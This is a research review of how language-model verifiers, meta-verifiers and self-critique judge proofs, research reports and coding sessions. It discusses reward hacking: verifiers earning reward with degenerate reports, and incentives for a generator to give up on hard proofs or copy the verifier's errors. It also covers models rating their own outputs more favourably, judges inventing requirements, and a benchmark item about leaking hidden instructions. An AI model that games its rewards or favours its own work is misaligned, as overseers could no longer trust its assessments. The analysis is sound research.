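The smallest model still seemed too lenient on the team's own test set. Its accuracy by error type implies that training raised its TNR from 44% to 57%, while its TPR stayed at about 90%. Two-thirds of the training examples were valid proofs. Kong and colleagues' verifier became too strict when most of its added examples were invalid. Both results fit the idea that the mix of labels determines how readily a verifier accepts. Requiring unanimous verdicts may also have removed the subtle errors that the verifier most needed to learn from.

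Variety in the training data seems to matter a great deal. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on about 3,000 human labels, starting from the same model as the smallest ProofVerifier. Each of the two did best on proofs from its own source. On the other's test set, ProofVerifier was 4.9 points more accurate than the starting model, while the judge was 7.0 points less accurate, even though its human labels were probably more reliable.

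Yang and colleagues also retrained the smallest model on less varied data. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9% with fewer methods of generating proofs, to 72.9% with fewer problem sources, and to 74.1% with fewer models writing the proofs. Only the first result was below the untrained model's 71.6%. Each reduced dataset kept only 32–44% of the examples, so some of the loss may come from having less data. But the dataset with fewer proof-writing models was smaller than the one with fewer problem sources and still led to higher accuracy, so the amount of data can't explain all of the loss.

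Rewarding the verifier for correct verdicts can also damage its reports. It sometimes wrote repetitive or incoherent text but still received full reward because its verdict was right. Once such text became noticeable, the model often broke down within 5 to 10 training steps. The team had DeepSeek-V3.1 check each report for these defects and cancel the reward if it found any. This filter kept training stable, but it can't replace a meta-verifier because it doesn't check whether the reported faults are real.

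Report length caused a related problem, which the team addressed by changing how much each word fragment (token) counts in training. For a group of G reports with lengths L₁ to L_G, the weight of each token in report i is

weight = 0.6 × 1 / (G × L_i) + 0.4 × 1 / (L₁ + … + L_G)

The first term gives every report the same total weight, so each token counts for more in a short report. Used alone, it reinforced quick acceptances until the reports were nearly empty. The second term gives every token the same weight. Used alone, it made the reports longer and more repetitive.

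### Separating training, the rubric and meta-verification

All three teams each compared a model before and after training, so the change in its scores can be credited to training. That comparison doesn't show whether the model learned to find errors or to match the graders' strictness, and only Mahdavi and colleagues tested this directly.

The effect of a general rubric is harder to isolate, because the human labels already reflect one. A model trained to match those labels learns the graders' standard even if its prompt doesn't state it. This may be why Mahdavi and colleagues' two prompts produced very different verdicts before training but led to similar results after it. None of these teams tried a better experiment than changing the prompt, which would be to have experts label the same proofs under two different rubrics and then train one verifier on each set of labels.

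Kong and colleagues made the only direct comparison that tests meta-verification on proofs, and they found a gain of 2.6 points. Their meta-verifier was given the experts' descriptions of the errors, whereas the reward for verdicts used only whether the proof was valid. So the gain, if it is real, could come from having a second model check the verifier's reasons or from giving the verifier more expert information about each proof.

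Mahdavi and colleagues tried something close to meta-verification without extra training, having a model read several judgments of the same proof and choose the best one. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of valid proofs that were accepted (the TPR) fell from 99% to 91%. The method did not help the model pick the best of several proofs, which depends on how it ranks them and not on how strict it is, so the second reading seems mainly to have made the model stricter.

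## Comparisons with self-critique

Self-critique covers several arrangements, and how well it works depends on which one a study tests. There are at least four ways for a language model to judge an answer:

1. The model that wrote the answer judges it at the end of the same response.
2. The same model judges the answer afresh, as a new task.
3. A different model judges it.
4. The model judges its own answer after training that rewards accurate self-assessment.

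All but the third are forms of self-critique. A rubric-trained verifier can also critique its own work, as DeepSeek's final model does when it checks the proofs it writes.

A model that judges an answer just after writing it still has any faulty reasoning in its context. It may also favour the answer because the answer is marked as its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Giving the answer to the same model in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it, removes both influences but doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge that may have caused the error.

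### Verifier gain

Suppose a model, the solver, keeps answering a question until a verifier accepts one of its answers. The verifier is useful if the accepted answers are correct more often than the solver's answers in general. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference the verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver accuracy

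The first term uses the VerifierBench formula for the share of accepted proofs that are valid, with the solver's accuracy in place of p. For example, a solver with an accuracy of 0.6 gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones out of 100. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate (1 − TNR) of 0.5 accepts 54 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of these 74 accepted answers, 73% are correct, so the gain is 0.13. If the false acceptance rate is 0.8, the verifier accepts 32 wrong answers, only 63% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gain falls to 0.03.

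Resampling may improve accuracy by less than the verifier gain. Suppose a solver always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. The first verifier above would have a gain of 0.14, but resampling would not help, because new attempts at the questions the solver fails would also be wrong. Lu and colleagues tested 144 solver–verifier pairs with up to ten attempts per question and found that pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more. Verifier gain is therefore a good way to rank pairs and an upper limit on the improvement.

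### Judging its own answers and other models' answers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. These included mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles and factual questions, and a program could check every answer. In the main comparison, 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families each judged their own solutions, those from other models in their family, and those from other families.

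Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions, slightly larger when they judged solutions from other models in the same family, and largest when they judged solutions from other families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own solutions. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written, and slightly fewer of the wrong solutions from other families.

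Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models favour solutions that resemble their own. The more closely a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted from that solver. The other is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. The team found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained almost nothing from judging themselves again, while the other two families gained a little. A model that has already fixed the errors it can recognise will find few more on a second check. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek are also better solvers, and a comparison of four families can't separate the effect of self-checking from that of ability.

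Part of the pattern follows from the formula. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.5 adds 0.13 to a solver with an accuracy of 0.6, but only 0.04 to one with an accuracy of 0.9, which has fewer wrong answers to remove. Many of the solvers a strong model judges in other families are weaker than it is, so its gain would be larger there than on its own solutions even if it judged every solution equally well. The formula doesn't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, but a strong solver's remaining errors may be hard for any judge to catch. A cleaner test would have a model and an equally capable model from another family judge the same solutions.

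Comparing the Qwen models before and after their reasoning training shows the same pattern. The training raised Qwen3's solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average, but it also made Qwen3 accept more of its own wrong solutions. After the training, Qwen3 gained less from verifying its own solutions and more from verifying those of other model families.

Verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid much more easily than it can solve the puzzle, but it usually can't check a fact without already knowing it.

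These results support using a different model as the judge, but they don't show whether a trained verifier is better than self-critique. Lu and colleagues only prompted their verifiers, without special training. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the correctness of the final answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Self-verification on olympiad solutions

Hard2Verify tests how well models verify the steps of their own reasoning. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions held since 2024. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, with three rounds of review, and marked 58% of them correct. The three models then judged every step, including their own.

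GPT-5 and Gemini tended to accept correct steps more often when the steps were their own. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less with which model had written the solution. Claude accepted nearly everything regardless of which model had written it.

Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. Pandit and colleagues see this as evidence that models struggle to find their own mistakes. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's errors may therefore be the hardest to catch, and Gemini could have scored low on them without favouring its own work. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is the more reliable self-critic of the two. GPT-5's results are also evidence against a general rule that models are worst at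 judging themselves.

The team also found that, on all but a few problems, each model correctly judged a larger share of its own steps than it had written correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. However, a verifier can match the solve rate just by accepting every step. If 6 of the 10 steps in a solution are correct, a verifier that accepts all 10 is right about 6 of them. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

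The amount of reasoning also affects how well a model judges. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort judgments made almost no difference. A fair comparison between a separate verifier and self-critique should therefore give both the same amount of reasoning. A model that judges its proof in the same response may have used most of its length limit on the proof, while a separate verifier can use its full limit for judging.

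### Revising an answer without outside help

Self-correction requires a model to revise its answer as well as judge it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) points out that such findings apply to particular models, prompts and tasks, and do not show that language models can never correct themselves. Studies from 2026 show more clearly when self-correction helps.

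Revision can fix wrong answers and break right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls the share of wrong answers that it fixes the recovery rate, and the share of right answers that it breaks the harm rate. If A is the accuracy before revision, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

This makes revision riskier for a model that is already accurate. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 right on its first attempt. Revision corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers (a 27% recovery rate) but made 31 of its right answers wrong (a 2.5% harm rate), leaving it with four fewer right answers. About half of its first attempts had hit a limit on reasoning length, so some of the changes may have come from the extra reasoning that revision allowed.

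Zhang tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 for reading comprehension. It also produced some large gains, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems, even though revision changed 19% of that model's right answers to wrong ones. But the model usually scores far higher than 17% on these problems when it writes out its working, so the second attempt may have helped mainly by giving it another chance to do so. Prompts and length limits also varied between combinations, which makes the totals hard to interpret.

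Asking a model to revise its answer can itself lower accuracy. In a separate test, Zhang gave 11 models the same reading-comprehension questions with five different revision prompts, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer lowered it more.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues found more encouraging results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). They asked five models to reconsider their answers on several kinds of task. The table gives accuracy before and after revision for three of these tasks. The logic task is to assign true or false to each variable so that a formula is true. The other two use multiple-choice questions from benchmarks of hard reasoning and expert knowledge.

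| Model | Logic formulas | Hard reasoning | Expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

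Revision helped most with the logic formulas. Claude Haiku corrected about three-quarters of its wrong answers there and made none of its right ones wrong. On the hard reasoning questions, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right ones wrong. The difference makes sense because a model can check a proposed solution to a formula clause by clause. A short program could do the same, so whether the solution works is a structural property, and this task has the least need for a language model as the judge.

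Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single attempt, so the revised answers also used more computation. Letting the model answer again without seeing its first answer would have shown how much of the gain came from self-critique.

### Finding errors and fixing them

A model might fail to correct itself because it can't tell that its answer is wrong, or because it can't find a better one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested these two causes separately in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write their reasoning one step at a time. If an answer was judged wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step and started again from there.

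This method raised accuracy by 20–40% when the model's answers were judged against the known answer. When the model had to judge its own answers, it wrongly rejected about a third of the right ones and accepted about a third of the wrong ones. Revision then made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Using the known answer gives the method an advantage, because a model that revises only its wrong answers can't make a right one wrong. Even so, the results suggest that these models could correct many of their errors if they were reliably told which answers were wrong, which is what a trained verifier is supposed to do.

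Samanta and colleagues also took nine judgments of each answer and revised it if any of them found an error. This caught 94.6% of the wrong answers but left only 30.9% of the right ones unrevised. Kong and colleagues' trained verifier still accepted 79% of valid proofs after eight checks. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast suggests that the untrained models wrongly flagged different answers each time.

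A simple safeguard made self-correction fix more answers than it broke. The system went back to the first answer if the model never accepted a revision, or if the model called the answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step. With this safeguard, self-correction also did better than two earlier methods on seven of the eight models.

A correct rejection doesn't help a model fix its answer if the explanation is useless. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example of a solution that counts 54 cases instead of 48. An untrained verifier marks it incorrect, but then derives 54 in its feedback and calls the answer correct. A model that reads this feedback has no reason to change its answer.

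Adding a rubric to the prompt doesn't necessarily stop a model from favoring its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with written criteria. Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. The bias was relatively low for criteria about following instructions, which leave less room for judgment.

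### Training a model to judge itself

The case for self-critique is much stronger if models can learn to do it well. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions without known answers. For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks some of the solutions that reached this answer, and the method discards the problem if the model rejects most of them. On the remaining problems, the model is rewarded for accepting solutions with the most common answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest one.

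The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three benchmarks are mathematical and the last consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Solving accuracy | Accuracy in judging itself |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.1% → 76.8% | 54.0% → 86.5% |
| AMC | 25.5% → 47.6% | 30.9% → 70.9% |
| AIME24 | 5.2% → 14.6% | 12.9% → 58.8% |
| GPQA | 29.9% → 36.2% | 35.7% → 58.4% |

A judge that accepts every answer is right as often as the solver is. Before training, the model's judgments were only 4 to 8 points more accurate than such a judge's, so it was probably accepting most of its wrong answers. After training, it did much better than such a judge on all four benchmarks. Accuracy can still mislead. On AIME24, about 85% of the trained model's answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 85%, while the model scored 58.8%.

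The better judgments improved the final answers only modestly. Across the four benchmarks, self-correction raised the trained model's accuracy from 43.8% to 45.8%. Before training, it had raised accuracy from 27.7% to 28.5%. Pan and colleagues used no expert labels, rubric or meta-verifier, so a model can learn to judge itself better without them. But the training labels came from the model's own majority answers, so an error that most of its solutions share can still be labelled correct.

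### DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2 combines self-critique with a rubric and a meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues found that when their generator wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof using the verifier's feedback. This is the most direct evidence for using a separate trained verifier, but the team gives no figures for it.

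The generator also started out as a copy of the verifier. If the generator in this comparison was such a copy, it had already learned to assess proofs and still passed its own bad ones. Judging its proofs in the same response in which it wrote them may have made it more lenient, or it may have lost some of its skill as a judge while learning to write proofs. Giving the same generator its proofs again in a new prompt would help separate these explanations, but Shao and colleagues don't report doing this.

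They decided to train the generator to assess itself as the verifier would. It writes a proof and then a self-assessment that uses the same rubric and ends with a score. Its instructions warn that it will lose reward if it passes off a wrong proof as correct. When the response has the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z, the reward for the self-assessment, is the product of R_score and R_meta, as in the verifier's own training, except that the verifier's score replaces the expert's. The table shows the rewards for typical cases, assuming that the ratings follow the rubric.

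| Proof, as scored by the verifier | Self-assessment | R_Y | R_Z | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | Score 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct (1) | Score 0, with an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor error (0.5) | Score 0.5, with the real error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor error (0.5) | Score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Wrong (0) | Score 0, with the real error | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong (0) | Score 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

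A generator that has written a wrong proof gets a reward of 0 if it calls the proof correct and 0.24 if it reports the error. It gets the highest reward, 1, if it corrects the proof and then scores it accurately. The reward therefore encourages the generator to look for errors before it finishes, fix those it can, and report the rest.

The weights also limit how often the generator can benefit from deliberately writing an obviously wrong proof and accurately reporting its errors, which yields a reward of 0.24 every time. Suppose that a genuine attempt has a chance q of being correct, and that the generator scores its genuine attempts correctly 80% of the time. If every proof is either correct or wrong, and every accurate score comes with sound reasons, a genuine attempt yields an average reward of 0.76 × q + 0.24 × 0.8. This is more than 0.24 whenever q is above about 6%, so giving up yields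 more reward only on problems that the generator almost never solves. A larger weight on self-assessment would make giving up the better strategy on more problems.

In this scheme, an assessment counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier. Suppose the verifier misses an error and gives a wrong proof a score of 1. The generator receives a reward of 1 if it also scores the proof 1, but only 0.76 if it notices the error and scores the proof 0. This reward does not train the generator to judge proofs better than the verifier does, though it may come to judge them as well, because it learns to reproduce the verifier's mistakes along with its correct judgments.

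### Refinement through self-assessment

Shao and colleagues tested the trained generator on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A single response often didn't have enough room for the generator to fix every error it had found, so they gave it back its proof and self-assessment and asked for a better version. They stopped when it gave its own proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. They ran this process 32 times for each problem.

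The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the team allowed more attempts. For each problem, they also picked the proof the generator had rated highest. These proofs scored well above the average, so the generator's ratings distinguished its better proofs from its worse ones, at least by the standard used to grade them.

That standard was the majority verdict of 32 reports from DeepSeek's final verifier. The generator is closely related to this verifier, so it will appear to assess itself accurately even when both miss the same error. The rise in scores shows that the verifier rated the proofs higher after refinement, but only expert grades could show how much the proofs had improved. Shao and colleagues add that, on contest problems it failed to solve fully, the generator usually identified real faults in its proofs, but they don't say how often.

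### Whether training, the rubric or the separate judge makes the difference

None of these studies holds the model fixed and varies only rubric training and meta-verification. Lu and colleagues varied who judged the answers but trained none of the judges. Pan and colleagues trained models to judge themselves, but without a rubric or a meta-verifier. Kong and colleagues found that a model judged much better after training on expert labels, but they tested it both times on a shared set of proofs, not on proofs it had just written. DeepSeek's comparison of its generator with its verifier comes closest, but DeepSeek published no figures for it and used the verifier's own judgment as the standard.

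The evidence only partly supports the claim that trained verifiers beat self-critique. Untrained models are often poor judges of their own reasoning, and a judge from another model family often helps more. Training can greatly improve a judge, but it can also make a model better at critiquing its own work. How much the rubric and the meta-verifier contribute is still unknown.

In a direct test, one model would write a set of proofs and experts would grade them. One copy of the model would receive no training as a judge, another would train on expert scores, and a third would train on expert scores and with a meta-verifier. Each copy would judge these proofs with the same amount of reasoning. To measure the effect of judging in the same response, the untrained model would also assess each proof immediately after writing it. Experts would need to check the reported faults as well as the verdicts,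 because meta-verification might make the reported faults more accurate without improving the verdicts, as it did in DeepSeek's experiment.

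## Evidence from outside mathematics

Mathematicians agree about most proofs, which makes proofs convenient for training and testing verifiers. Developers also want to judge arguments, medical answers, research reports and software, where a rubric may be harder to apply. In *CAPE*, published in December 2025, shortly after DeepSeekMath-V2, Ball of Superficial Labs claims that rubric-trained verifiers work in these areas too. Other teams have since compared rubric judges with human labels in several fields, but they mostly tested general-purpose models not trained on the rubric.

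### How CAPE trains a verifier

CAPE uses short programs to check structural requirements and trained verifiers to check semantic ones. Ball describes three stages of training for a verifier:

1. Experts score 500 to 1,000 examples with a draft rubric. If they disagree too often, the developer makes the rubric more precise.
2. A language model learns from examples to give each output a score and a list of faults. It has to say where each fault is and what is wrong.
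3. A separate meta-verifier checks whether the listed faults exist. The developer removes training examples that contain invented faults, or gives them less weight.

Having experts try out the rubric first shows whether people can apply it consistently before anyone trains a model on it. Ball measures their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that works for any number of judges:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

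Observed agreement is how often two judges give the same answer. Chance agreement is how often they would agree by guessing, with each answer as common as it actually was. Kappa measures how far observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, and Ball requires it to be above 0.7. Expert agreement exceeded this threshold for the soundness of arguments (0.73) and the validity of proofs (0.71), but not on the rubric for the correctness of code (0.68).

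CAPE's meta-verifier also filters reports once the verifier is in use, scoring each reported fault separately and keeping only those above a threshold. It can therefore delete an invented fault and keep the rest of the report, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier rates the report as a whole. A higher threshold deletes more invented faults, but also more real ones. Ball doesn't say how the meta-verifier was trained. The paper gives DeepSeek's product of three rewards as the training objective but doesn't explain how this fits with learning from examples.

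The verifiers then help train another model. When a verifier finds a fault in one of that model's answers, a language model rewrites the answer. The new version joins the training data only if it passes the same check. Ball ran three rounds of this process on an 8-billion-parameter model, using arguments, proofs and code.

### Scores from the same kind of verifier

The table gives Ball's main results for semantic properties. Rubric scores run from 0 to 1. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to plain-language principles, and developers then train it on the results.

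| | Arguments | Proofs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, untrained model | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Rubric score, Constitutional AI | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Rubric score, CAPE | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Verifier's correlation with experts | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

CAPE seems to beat self-critique by a wide margin, but the rubric scores came from learned verifiers of the kind that selected CAPE's training examples. If such a verifier fails to detect a certain type of fault, training on the answers it passes won't remove that fault, and the finished model will still get a high score. The Constitutional AI model wasn't trained on answers selected by the verifier, so it couldn't adapt to the verifier in this way. CAPE might therefore have scored higher even if the two models' answers had been equally good.

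Some of the improvement is probably real, because CAPE's model also produced more correct final answers or programs. Ball reports that it got 76–80% right, compared with 66–72% for a model trained on human preferences. That is a relative gain of 12–16%, while the two models' rubric scores differ by 31–40%. The two scales measure different things, so the contrast is only suggestive. Ball gives no correctness figures for Constitutional AI.

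The comparison also tests the models that the two methods produced. Nobody checked whether the verifier or the self-critic was right more often on the same outputs. The wording of the principles may explain part of the gap. When Ball tested Constitutional AI on structural requirements, replacing general principles with ones written for each task cut violations from 10.1% to 7.5%. Ball doesn't say which version produced the semantic results, and doesn't report a self-critic that used the verifier's rubric.

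The correlations with experts are the most direct evidence that the verifiers judge well, but they don't measure how strict the verifiers are. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave a correlation unchanged, but the verifier would pass many more bad outputs. The true positive and true negative rates would show this, but Ball reports neither.

The correlations are also surprisingly high, given how often the experts disagreed. If each expert's score is the true score plus an independent error, even a perfect verifier can't exceed this limit:

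highest correlation with one expert = √(correlation between two experts)

With kappa as a rough substitute for the correlation between experts, the limits are 0.85 for arguments, 0.84 for proofs and 0.82 for code. Ball's verifiers match or slightly exceed all three. These limits may be too low, because a near miss can count as a complete disagreement in kappa. Averaging several experts' scores would also raise the limits, but Ball doesn't say how many experts scored each output in this comparison.

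The paper is also inconsistent about what its numbers mean. One passage gives 0.84 to 0.87 as the correlation between a verifier's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it. A summary of the effect of verifier size shows a correlation rising from 0.71 to 0.87. In the detailed results, however, 0.71 is the rubric score of a model trained with the smallest verifier, and each field has only one verifier correlation.

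### Fewer invented faults

Ball reports that verifiers invented faults 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% of the time with it. Ball doesn't say whether these are shares of reports or of individual faults, or who or what checked the faults. If the meta-verifier checked them, the 4% figure would depend on the judgment of the model being evaluated.

If the figures are shares of reported faults and people checked them, 81 of every 100 reported faults would be real and 19 invented. A meta-verifier that kept all the real faults would have to remove about 82% of the invented ones to bring their share down to 4%. But one that also threw out half of the real faults could reach 4% too, and the user would lose about 40 useful comments. Ball doesn't report how many real faults survive.

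A second developer reports a benefit from a similar check outside mathematics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a general-purpose language model, describes a judge that compares answers on tasks with no checkable result. During the judge's training, a second verifier called MetaRM lowers the reward when the judge prefers the right answer for bad reasons. In a test over 200 training steps, the judge trained with MetaRM did 0.5–3% better on every benchmark than the judge trained without it. Kong and colleagues' experiment with proofs found similarly small gains from meta-verification. The MetaRM result concerns the judge's choices and doesn't show how many of its reasons were true.

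Other researchers can't easily check CAPE's figures. Ball released the programs, their format and synthetic versions of the datasets, but not the trained models or the full training data, which includes proprietary medical records. It is also unclear which models Ball used. The paper names Llama 4 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, but those sizes match Meta's Llama 3 family, and it isn't clear that Meta ever released Llama 4 in them. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

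### Agreement that comes from running a program

Ball argues that many judgments seem subjective only because the question is vague. As evidence, Ball reports that five annotators judged 500 outputs in three ways. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 when they were asked whether an output was good medical advice. It was 0.73 when they were asked whether the output recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons not to take them, and 0.98 when they ran a program and reported any violation it found.

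The last figure is weak evidence about human or model judgment, because a program returns the same result for the same input, whoever runs it. The experts who applied CAPE's semantic rubrics reached only 0.68 to 0.73. The three questions also test different things. For example, a doctor could recommend an approved drug and mention every reason not to take it, but still have made the wrong diagnosis.

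For the question about approved drugs, the annotators agreed 84.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. These published figures imply a chance agreement of about 43%, but two people guessing on a yes-or-no question agree at least 50% of the time. Either the annotators had more than two options, or Ball measured percentage agreement in some other way.

Ball's comparison with self-critique has the same weakness. Different models agreed 99.7% of the time when they used CAPE and 67% when they wrote Constitutional AI critiques. But the 99.7% applies only to structural requirements, which a program checks after a model converts the output into a structured form. A fair comparison would measure how often two separately trained verifiers agree on a semantic property, and the paper doesn't report this. It attributes both percentages to its study of annotators, but neither figure appears in that study.

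As independent support, Ball cites Su, Yu and colleagues' *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains* (2025). They found that language models given a reference answer largely agree on whether another answer is correct in fields such as medicine, chemistry and economics. A later version, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), describes the verifiers as "generative, reference-based" and says that the references came from experts, existing texts or language models. But deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound without a reference. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right, since different models often make the same mistakes.

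### Checking research reports and coding sessions

The voting experiments by Peng and colleagues were part of a larger test called RuVerBench, which they published in June 2026. Each of its 2,458 items contains a language model's output, one yes-or-no criterion and a human label. About two-thirds concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern coding sessions, in which a model edits a software project in up to 180 turns. These sessions average 49,400 tokens.

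In one example, the criterion is that the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused but mentioned its hidden rule against sharing secrets. A language-model judge passed the session because the assistant had refused, but a human labeled it a fail because the refusal revealed the rule.

Hired annotators and the researchers' own team labelled every item separately. The two teams agreed on 90.4% of items (a kappa of 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, including one that required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date.

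The table shows balanced accuracy. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models, all of them prompted and none trained on these criteria.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Researchers' own annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9% | 77.1% |
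| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best models did about as well as people on research reports, and two of them beat the researchers' annotators on coding sessions. The comparison in the table favours the annotators, because whenever both teams agreed, their verdict became the correct label.

These scores are far higher than those for proofs on VerifierBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy was 71.5% and gpt-oss-120b's was 67%. A criterion that covers one thing is easier to check than a whole proof, and many of the criteria in RuVerBench are close to structural. If we leave out Llama-3.1-8B, which performed at about chance level on research reports, the other 17 models averaged 93.8% on criteria about format and 87.8% on criteria about logic.

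An error rate of 10% can still cause many false alarms when most criteria are met. The coding sessions met 698 criteria and violated only 145. If GPT-5.4 was wrong equally often on met and violated criteria, it would have caught about 130 violations and falsely reported about 74 others, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.4 was especially strict on coding sessions and often treated optional steps as requirements.

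Peng and colleagues read the models' mistakes and found two common kinds. In the first, a judge accepted partial evidence. For example, Qwen3.5-27B passed a table that lacked several required details because it included others. In the second, a judge added a requirement that wasn't in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a filter for copied code because the answer hadn't called the filter a necessary safeguard. A judge can also replace the criterion with a different standard of good behaviour. One criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a session in English because the user had written in English.

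A model's strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding sessions and lenient with research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient with coding sessions and strict about facts and format in reports. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's strictness on one kind of output applies to another.

### Instructions and batches

Peng and colleagues also had six of the models judge a fifth of the items with a strict prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence, and a flexible one, which allowed equivalent wording. No single wording was best for every judge. On research reports, neither prompt changed any model's score by more than 4 points. On coding sessions, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

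Judging several criteria in one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. On research reports, this usually lowered scores by a few points, though Qwen3.5-27B improved slightly. The losses were much larger on coding sessions. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call and 35.4 with five, which would take it from about 81% to no better than guessing. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two. The evidence for each criterion may be anywhere in a long session, and a judge checking five criteria at once apparently misses much of it.

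The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. A fifth of the coding items is about 169, and only about 29 of those would be violations if the proportions match the full set. The overall score is an average over four types of criteria, some with fewer than 25 items, so a few verdicts can move it by several points. But the losses from large batches are too big and too consistent to be due to chance. The gains from majority voting were much smaller than these losses.

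### Consistent verdicts that experts dispute

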